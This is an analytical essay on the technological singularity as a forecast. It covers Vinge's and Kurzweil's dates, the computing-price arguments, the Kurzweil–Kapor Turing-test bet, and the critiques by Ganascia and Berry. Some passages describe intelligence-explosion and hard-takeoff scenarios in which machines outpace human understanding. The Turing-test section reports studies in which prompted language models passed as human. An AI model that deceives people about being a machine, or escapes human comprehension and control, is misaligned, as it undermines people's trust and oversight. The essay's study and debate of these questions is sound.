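# The technological singularity as a forecast: Kurzweil, his critics Ganascia and Berry, and the record of AI timelines

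## What is the technological singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. Authors disagree about what would set it off and whether it would last hours or decades, among other details. For most of its history the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers, but in 2026 it reached the business press. Mullick reported in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (2026) that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declared in July that AI had entered the singularity, and that experts disagreed about whether it had. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has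 begun* (2026) that the singularity was evidently in its early stages.

The best-known advocate of the singularity is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who has spent decades extrapolating the growth of computing. Its critics include two French computer scientists. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor at Sorbonne University in Paris, wrote a book that treats the singularity as a myth. Gérard Berry, who designed the programming language Esterel and taught at the Collège de France, is known for describing the computer as fast, rigorous and completely stupid. People have used the word "singularity" for several different things, so judging the forecast requires knowing what Kurzweil and others have predicted.

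### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, died in February 1957. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not mention a mechanism, a date or intelligent machines.

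Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, whereas 1/x just grows without limit near x = 0. Ulam's sentence doesn't make clear whether von Neumann had the technical meaning in mind, but that meaning would fit a breakdown of prediction better than growth without limit.

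The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, before they could build one.

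Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The passage is the earliest quotation in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and judged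 that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technology that nobody properly absorbed.

Kurzweil widened the idea again in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), from the Kurzweil Library, defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary and technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He also finds this idea in von Neumann's remark, which he takes to mean that human progress multiplies by a constant. That reading is generous, since Ulam's sentence describes acceleration but doesn't specify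 a curve.

### Five claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and notes that many writers, including Vinge, combine several of them. Five claims matter most for forecasting.

Accelerating change is the claim that technology feeds on its own progress, so that each decade brings more change than the last. In a 2007 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped found, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished this modest claim from a much stronger version, which holds that technology follows curves so smooth that forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive.

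Vinge himself called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that we can't predict what happens beyond it, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as clever as that mind.

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in machine ability, caused by machines that design better machines. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. Growth of this kind need not follow a smooth curve.

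Kurzweil also forecasts a merger, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* that there will be no distinction between human and machine after the singularity. His account of how the two events are related varies. The book describes the singularity as the culmination of the merger, but on the book's question-and-answer page, Kurzweil calls the merger "just the precursor" and says the singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so fast that unenhanced people cannot follow. Because merging with machines is so different from being overtaken by them, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, counts two separate singularities, one of artificial superintelligence and one of enhanced humans. Writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as salvation, and Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing them up.

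Finally there is the mathematical singularity, a point in time at which a modelled quantity grows to infinity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "singularity" alone for infinite change in finite time, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. He adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent infinite change. Hardly anyone defends the mathematical version. Kurzweil says that growth rates will be extreme but finite, and Vinge explained in slides for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Sandberg complains that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, though an objection to infinity doesn't affect the other four claims.

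Some of these claims can be true without the others. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If people are at 100 on some scale and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines draw level in year 45 and reach 110 five years later. They overtake humanity without any acceleration, let alone an explosion. Sandberg suggests that the event might still feel abrupt, because people notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it.

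Conversely, technology could accelerate for a century while every machine remained a tool, which is the glut Vinge described. An intelligence explosion could leave people behind, as Good expected, without any merger between people and machines. People could also merge with machines gradually, through brain implants, without an intelligence explosion. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they amount to a break in history. On a cosmic scale, he sees them as one more step towards complexity, no more important than earlier ones.

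Yudkowsky points out that the modest versions of accelerating change, the horizon and the intelligence explosion support one another, while the strong versions conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe 2099. That person is predicting what minds beyond the horizon will do, and assuming that those minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did. Critics of "the singularity" therefore have to specify which version they mean.

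### How the curves differ

Much of the argument depends on the shape of growth. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time. Kurzweil claims that information technology grows this way because cheaper computing attracts more investment, which speeds up improvement. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

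In the table, each quantity starts at 1. The exponential one doubles every period. The first super-exponential one multiplies by 2, then by 3, and so on. The second is 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of periods. The logistic one almost doubles each period at first but has a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Exponential | Super-exponential, always finite | Super-exponential, infinite at period 10 | Logistic |
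|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 1.67 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 5,040 | 2.5 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 362,880 | 5 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | no finite value | 91.2 |

At period 4 the exponential column is at 16 and the logistic column is at 13.9. With noisy measurements, an observer could easily mistake one for the other and would learn the difference only later. Whether a mathematical singularity is coming depends on how the growth rate changes. Size is a poor guide, since the column that reaches infinity is the smallest of all at period 8.

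Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than one per cent of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The story shows how easy it is to overlook exponential growth in its early stages. But the pads must stop spreading when they fill the lake, and until then they keep doubling at the same rate. An exponential curve has no "knee", the point after which Kurzweil says growth turns explosive. The apparent knee moves to a later date if the same curve is drawn over a longer period, with a taller vertical axis.

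### Levels of machine ability

Forecasts also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across the general range of intellectual tasks rather than at one task such as chess, and to superintelligence, which is ability well beyond the human level. Good required a machine to surpass every person at every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that only runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

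Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effect on the world, so a forecaster can use it without settling what intelligence is. In a passage that Hutter quotes, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. He argues that if superhuman machines brought a comparable jump, the economy might double every month or even every week. Growth that fast would show up in ordinary statistics, but a superintelligence that nobody used would not. A large number of merely competent machines might also transform the economy without being superintelligent.

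### Four tests of a forecast

A coherent forecast needs four things: an event defined clearly enough that an enthusiast and a sceptic would agree on whether it had happened, a mechanism by which the event should follow from the present state of things, a date or probability, and an observation that would refute the forecast. When forecasters fix in advance the observation that will settle the matter, they call it a resolution criterion.

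Forecasts are harder to refute when they are given as probabilities. If a meteorologist gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not necessarily bad, but a hundred such forecasts followed by a hundred dry days would show that the meteorologist was unreliable. The singularity is supposed to happen only once, so a probability for it alone cannot be tested over repeated cases. This is a reason to ask forecasters to predict earlier milestones as well.

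Requiring a mechanism rules out some definitions of the singularity. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay mentions an old one, the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Any logistic curve has such a moment. Yudkowsky objects that a definition alone gives no premises, conclusion or reason to care.

Vinge's 1993 paper forecasts that progress in hardware will lead to greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, which is specific enough to test. Vinge also described what failure would look like. Engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and there would be very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up. In 2005 he added two more signs, failing software projects and weak demand for new hardware. But he also wrote in the 1993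 paper that if the singularity can happen, it will, and without the dates no observation could count against that claim.

Kurzweil predicts that accelerating returns will bring about the singularity in 2045, but he does not clearly define the event. He describes it as a merger of humans and machines, a nearly vertical stretch of a curve, and the moment when unenhanced people can no longer keep up, but these three things might happen decades apart. His one quantitative claim about it is that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, but checking this would require a unit that measures both.

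The announcements of 2026 raise the same problem. Altman described the transition as part of one continuous exponential, with no decisive tipping point. If he is right, people may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Vinge foresaw this difficulty in 2005 when he distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may argue even afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors. It would be unmistakable, but its absence so far would be weak evidence against it, since its advocates expect no warning signs.

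### Can a prediction horizon be a forecast?

The horizon poses a stranger problem, because it is a forecast that forecasting will fail. The image comes from the physics of black holes. Nothing inside a black hole's event horizon, not even light, can reach an observer outside, and at the singularity in the centre, according to a Stephen Hawking passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, the ability to predict the future would break down. Taken literally, the analogy rules out any statement about life after superhuman intelligence. Yet Vinge writes in the abstract of his paper that "the human era will be ended", and later he expects the world beyond to have extremely fast networks and minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves.

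Kurzweil defends making predictions about what lies beyond the horizon. Physicists have never been inside a black hole, he says, yet they reason successfully about what black holes are like. Hutter takes a middle position: people watching a society of accelerated machine minds would soon fail to understand it, but they could still monitor some coarse statistical properties. Chess shows on a small scale that someone can know a good deal about the outcome of a superior mind's actions without knowing what it will do next. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong horizon by pointing out that nobody can predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, without playing as well as it does. But a weak player could still have predicted, with good odds, that Deep Blue would beat another weak player.

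So the claim that "the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable" is too strong, and it is nearly empty, because almost any future would be consistent with it. A weaker claim, about how accurate forecasters will be, can be a real forecast. It would have to say that predictions get worse abruptly, since they always get worse with distance, and people in 1900 could not have described the year 2000 in much detail either. One could collect ten-year forecasts of economic output, life expectancy or the price of energy, made both before and after some stated date, and score them once the ten years had passed. A horizon would mean that the later forecasts did much worse than the earlier ones, and worse than simple extrapolation used to do. Vinge's softer wording of 2005, that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", could be tested this way, but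 he attached no measure to it.

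## How does Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil derives both dates from the falling price of computing. He extends the historical trend until a cheap computer can perform as many calculations per second as a human brain, adds about ten years for the software, and arrives at human-level AI by 2029. He then extends the trend until the computing power that people build in a year far exceeds that of all human brains combined, which gives 2045. The argument depends on a law that keeps the trend going, an estimate of the brain's computing power, and a reason to think that intelligence will follow from hardware.

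### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the trend to two kinds of feedback. First, each advance helps to produce the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Second, cheaper computing attracts more investment, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

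He applies the law to biology as well as technology. The first steps of life took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, whereas the World Wide Web spread within a few years. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives roughly that figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800.

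Nobody can check either total, because progress in general has no unit. A list of milestones is a poor substitute. People know recent history in more detail and count smaller recent events as turning points, so the milestones on almost any list will cluster near the present, even if change has been steady. Kurzweil's dates depend on the price of computing, which does have a unit.

### The price of computing

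Kurzweil calculated how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The series covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. He plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001, he thought it was doubling every year.

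Kurzweil's model assumes that computing power rises in proportion to what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use. Together, these assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

Kurzweil's own later figures show rapid exponential growth in computing since 2005, but not the double exponential growth he expected. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. That is about thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book. If computing power per dollar had continued to double every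 year, the gain would have been about 262,000-fold, and larger still if the doubling time had kept shrinking. An advocate of the law compiled the figures using the best price achieved at each date, so they are unlikely to understate the trend.

In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. The price chart in his 2024 book runs to 2023, and its scale stops at 10¹² computations per second per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of more than ten, even after allowing for inflation. At one doubling every sixteen months, a tenfold shortfall is a delay of about four and a half years. That is a modest error for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but errors of this kind grow over the longer span to 2045.

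### Will the curve flatten?

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that natural growth processes follow S-curves, so growth that looks exponential is only the early part of such a curve. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they switched to transistors. By his count, computing had already gone through at least four such changes, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to bring the next one. A series of S-curves can add up to a continuing exponential if each new curve has a higher ceiling than the last.

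The reply shows that growth can outlast a technology, but not that it will continue at the same rate. That would require each successor to be ready on time and to improve as steeply as its predecessor did. If a successor arrives ten years late, growth stalls for ten years and every later date is delayed by ten years. Four successful changes are encouraging, but they are a small sample from which to infer a law. They also do not explain the trend, which might be partly the result of deliberate planning. Kurzweil himself reports the view of IBM's Randy Isaac that Moore's law is a set of industry expectations and goals.

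Kurzweil also agrees that the process has a ceiling. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), he puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Elsewhere in the book he estimates that a kilogram of well-organised matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without giving off much heat. His figure for a brain is about 10¹⁶, so physical limits allow plenty of growth beyond that level. He and Modis disagree about whether engineers will keep finding practical ways to achieve that growth before 2045.

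Another objection is to Kurzweil's choice of curves. *The Singularity Is Near* contains logarithmic plots of memory prices, processor speeds, internet hosts, genetic databases and citations in nanotechnology. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he seems to have cherry-picked them, and that he leaves out the many technologies that have violated his law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

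One of his own plots supports the complaint. It shows the clock speed of microprocessors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. The curve had flattened, since fast chips already ran at more than three billion cycles per second in 2005 and Kurzweil still described digital technology as running at several billion in 2024. But manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and computing kept getting cheaper. This is the kind of substitution he describes, though it helps only with problems that a programmer can divide among many processors.

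Some of his other examples have held up well. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of roughly 33,000 between 2005 and 2024. Kurzweil has also narrowed his claim. In 2001 he wrote that the law applies to all technology and to any true evolutionary process, but in 2024 he stated it for "information technologies like computing". The narrower law is easier to defend, but it gives less support to forecasts about medicine, nanotechnology or brain implants, which involve physical experiments as well as computation.

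### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, and multiplied the three numbers.

In 2005 Kurzweil added estimates that start from a small region of the nervous system and scale it up. The best known, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, uses the retina. The retina's image-processing layer detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions per second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so it would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A similar calculation from the part of the brain that locates sounds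 also gave about 10¹⁴, and one from a simulation of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought that copying a particular person's memories and personality might require simulating every neuron in detail, which would take 10¹⁹.

Kurzweil took the agreement between the regional estimates as a sign that they were about right. But they all depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain does comparable work, per gram or per neuron, to the region studied. If the tissue behind reasoning or language does something harder to compute, all the estimates are too low.

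Kurzweil answers that even a large error would hardly matter. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computation than he thinks, computers must double in power about ten more times, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In 2005 he estimated the delay at about eight years, which assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The table compares his estimated delays with the delays if doubling times stay constant.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Kurzweil's delay (2005) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 18 months |
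|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| 1 million | about 20 | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years | 30 years |
| 1 billion | about 30 | 21 years | 30 years | 40 years | 45 years |

Kurzweil is right that exponential growth turns huge errors in the brain estimate into delays of years or decades. At the growth rate he now reports, though, those delays are almost twice as long as he thought. The same reasoning doesn't apply to errors about software, because if researchers lack an idea, they can't calculate how many doublings of hardware it will take to find it.

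### Human-level AI by 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), six years before *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages. In 2005 he expected ordinary personal computers to match the brain's raw computing power by 2025, and thought that specialised chips and the unused capacity of computers on the internet could bring that date forward to about 2020. He wrote that the software would take about a decade longer.

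He has always said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. In the 2001 essay, he considered copying the brain's design the most compelling route to the software. He predicted that scanners would reveal how neurons connect, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record the details. In 2005 he supported the schedule with further exponential trends, reporting that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year.

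*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, notes that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing fast but does not measure that growth in years or compare it with progress in hardware. It is therefore unclear why the software should be ready on time, especially since understanding does not necessarily grow in proportion to the amount of scanning data.

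AI researchers mostly took another route. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil attributes the recent breakthroughs to neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Researchers had known the basic idea since the 1950s but could not afford the data and computing power that networks with many layers needed. According to Kurzweil, the amount of computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, and the method began to work.

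This history supports Kurzweil's hardware argument better than his account of the software. Cheap computing mattered as much as he said, and it mattered before anyone had a detailed map of the human brain. He also deserves some credit for listing the training of large neural networks on written documents as another possible route in 2001. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, his date will have been right even though his favoured method was not the one that worked.

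### The singularity in 2045

Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 starts with how much computing $1,000 would buy in the early 2030s. He expected it to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or 10²⁰ with specialised chips and borrowed capacity. He also expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers would perform between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so the computers built each year in the early 2030s would at least match the computing capacity of all humanity.

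Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains together perform. He chose 2045 because a trillion dollars would then buy a billion times that.

AI Impacts asks why the singularity should occur when computers are a billion times as powerful as the whole of humanity, rather than a thousand or a million times. Kurzweil also needs to explain why computers that match humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform the world. The project suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that he counts the computers produced in a year instead of all those in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only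 a few years. More seriously, he lists advantages of machines, such as accurate memory and the ability to work constantly at full capacity, without showing that they make a given machine better overall.

The 2045 date also requires computing power per dollar to double about every five months from 2032, because about thirty doublings separate 10¹⁷ from 10²⁶. Starting from the more favourable 10²⁰ would require twenty doublings, or about one every eight months. At the sixteen-month rate that Kurzweil reports in 2024, the thirty doublings would take until about 2072 and the twenty until about 2059. Higher spending could make up part of the difference, but a tenfold increase in the budget would bring either date forward by less than five years.

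In 2024 Kurzweil nevertheless kept the 2045 date and wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but he now describes the event differently. He predicts that people will connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will extend their minds "many millions-fold". The old figure compared a year's production of computers with all human intelligence, while the new one compares an enhanced mind with an ordinary one. Reaching the new figure requires progress in connecting brains to machines, which cannot be predicted from a price curve for computing.

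Kurzweil has since repeated the forecast, but the figures vary. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and that merging with machines will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. The same critique says that he presents the law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable, a conclusion that no extrapolation can support. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still gave 2029 as the date but predicted a millionfold increase by 2045 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, 2026). Two months later, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this was "a way of us expanding who we are". On that view the merger has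 in some sense begun, even without brain implants, so it is harder to say what would show that it had failed.

### Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own earlier predictions and judged 86 per cent of them correct. Such a score depends on how the scorer divides up a prediction and how much credit a near miss receives. For example, Kurzweil forecast in *Accelerating Intelligence* that computers would "disappear" by 2009. He predicted that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, everyone would always have a very fast wireless connection, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual reality. In 2009 many people carried smartphones and used wireless networks, but they still looked at ordinary screens. One scorer could count the wireless forecast as a success and the retinal displays as a failure, while another could mark the whole passage wrong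 because its main idea was that screens would disappear.

Loose wording makes other predictions hard to score. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that computers would read documents by themselves, "understanding and modeling what they have read", in the second decade of the century. Language models that learned from large collections of text appeared in that decade. People still dispute whether those models understood the text, and the prediction included no test that would settle it.

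Kurzweil's best evidence is that other forecasters have moved towards his date. When he first named 2029, many observers thought that no machine would ever pass the Turing test. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts, taken together, expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the date stood in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting the book, reached 2029 by May 2022, and later fell as low as 2026. This agreement doesn't confirm his forecast, since everyone could be reacting to the same impressive programs, but he held his view for two decades while most experts thought the date was far too early.

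Kurzweil also recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said describing the content of an image would be among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine, and estimated that success was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google presented a program that could do it. When a journalist asked about this, Poggio questioned whether the ability was true intelligence. Kurzweil concludes that people regard an ability as uniquely human until a machine has it, and then think less of it. The best way to prevent this is to agree on the test beforehand.

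### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 without specifying how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules to fill these gaps. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. One committee member represents Kurzweil, one represents Kapor, and the third should hold a middle position. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, so a full trial takes 24 hours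 of interviews. The foils and the computer may invent life stories, but no foil may have machine-enhanced intelligence.

The computer must pass two tests. It has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three foils. Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes both tests before the end of 2029.

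Three judges are a small sample. A computer completely indistinguishable from the foils would be ranked by luck and would pass the ranking test only a little more than half the time. Repeated trials would improve its chances. The rules require at least three trials in each session and allow sessions before the final one in 2029, but they do not specify how many trials the computer has to pass, so the committee has to make that important decision.

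The bet tests less than the full forecast for 2029, because a computer could converse convincingly but be unable to cook a meal or repair a roof. Kurzweil still thinks it tests a great deal, because a successful program would have to hide abilities far beyond those of the best humans in most fields. If it answered every mathematical question instantly, for example, it would reveal that it was a machine.

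In 2014, long before Kurzweil's 2029 deadline, the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. His refusal to accept weak evidence that his prediction had come true early makes his forecast more credible.

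Recent experiments are much more serious. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. A program that nobody could distinguish from a human would win half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games when the researchers instructed it to play a humanlike character, so participants picked it as the human significantly more often than the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent with the same instructions, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and LLaMa-3.1 won 38 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent.

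Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program seems. The successful models succeeded through their tone, humour and mistakes, and they needed people to tell them what character to play. That weakens the test as a measure of intelligence but does not affect the bet, whose rules do not forbid such instructions.

A longer conversation gives the judge more chances to catch the machine. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran the game with GPT-4 and no time limit, and only one participant mistook the program for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain the positive results elsewhere. The model could also explain the difference, because GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5. UC San Diego reports that models also passed as human in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute conversations.

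By late 2026, researchers were trying a harder version of the game. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one co-author, using ten years of that person's private messages. The co-author's friends and colleagues then had up to ten minutes to tell the real person from an impostor. When the system competed with other friends to imitate the co-author, the judges chose it in seven of ten rounds. When it competed with the co-author, they identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the experiment shows only that the judges had no easy way of exposing the machine.

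None of these experiments meets the conditions of the bet, which gives each judge two hours with every candidate, eight times as long as the longest version of Jones and Bergen's test. But the models tested are no longer the strongest, and three years remain. On Metaculus' question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters collectively gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

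## What do Ganascia and Berry object to?

Ganascia mainly disputes the step from computing power to intelligence, while Berry denies that the growth of computing power follows a natural law. Ganascia wrote a book against the singularity, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017). Berry's objections come from a talk on the future of computing that he gave in Paris in April 2019. The published minutes, *Où va l'informatique ?* (Berry, 2019), do not mention Kurzweil or the singularity, but they cover the chips on which Kurzweil's dates depend. Both men also said what they thought machines could and could not do, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 test some of those statements.

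### From computing power to intelligence

Ganascia stated his main objection in an interview with Gras (2014), *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*. He said that Kurzweil claims to be repeating John von Neumann's argument about exponential technology, but that von Neumann had made a different point, that technology can grow exponentially without being able to surpass people. This account is doubtful, since Ulam's one sentence about his conversation with von Neumann doesn't mention machines surpassing anyone. Ganascia and Kurzweil both read more into that sentence than it contains.

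The objection is logically sound. A curve of calculations per second measures only calculations per second, so Kurzweil needs a separate reason to expect intelligence from them. In his talk, Berry explained a basic result of computer science: Alan Turing showed that all computers can do the same computations, given enough memory. A supercomputer and the controller of a washing machine differ only in the time and cost of doing them. A faster computer therefore runs the same programs sooner, and if nobody has a program for some ability, speed alone won't supply one. But the result also supports Kurzweil's argument. If the brain's work is a kind of computation, an ordinary computer can do it, and speed determines whether it takes a second or a century.

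Philippe Leroux and Serge Larivée of the University of Montreal build on Ganascia's book in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), but go further than he did in 2014. They argue that exponential progress would make data processing more efficient but not more intelligent, because greater complexity creates no new properties. The history of neural networks counts against this argument, since cheaper computing turned a disappointing method from the 1950s into one that could translate languages and recognise faces.

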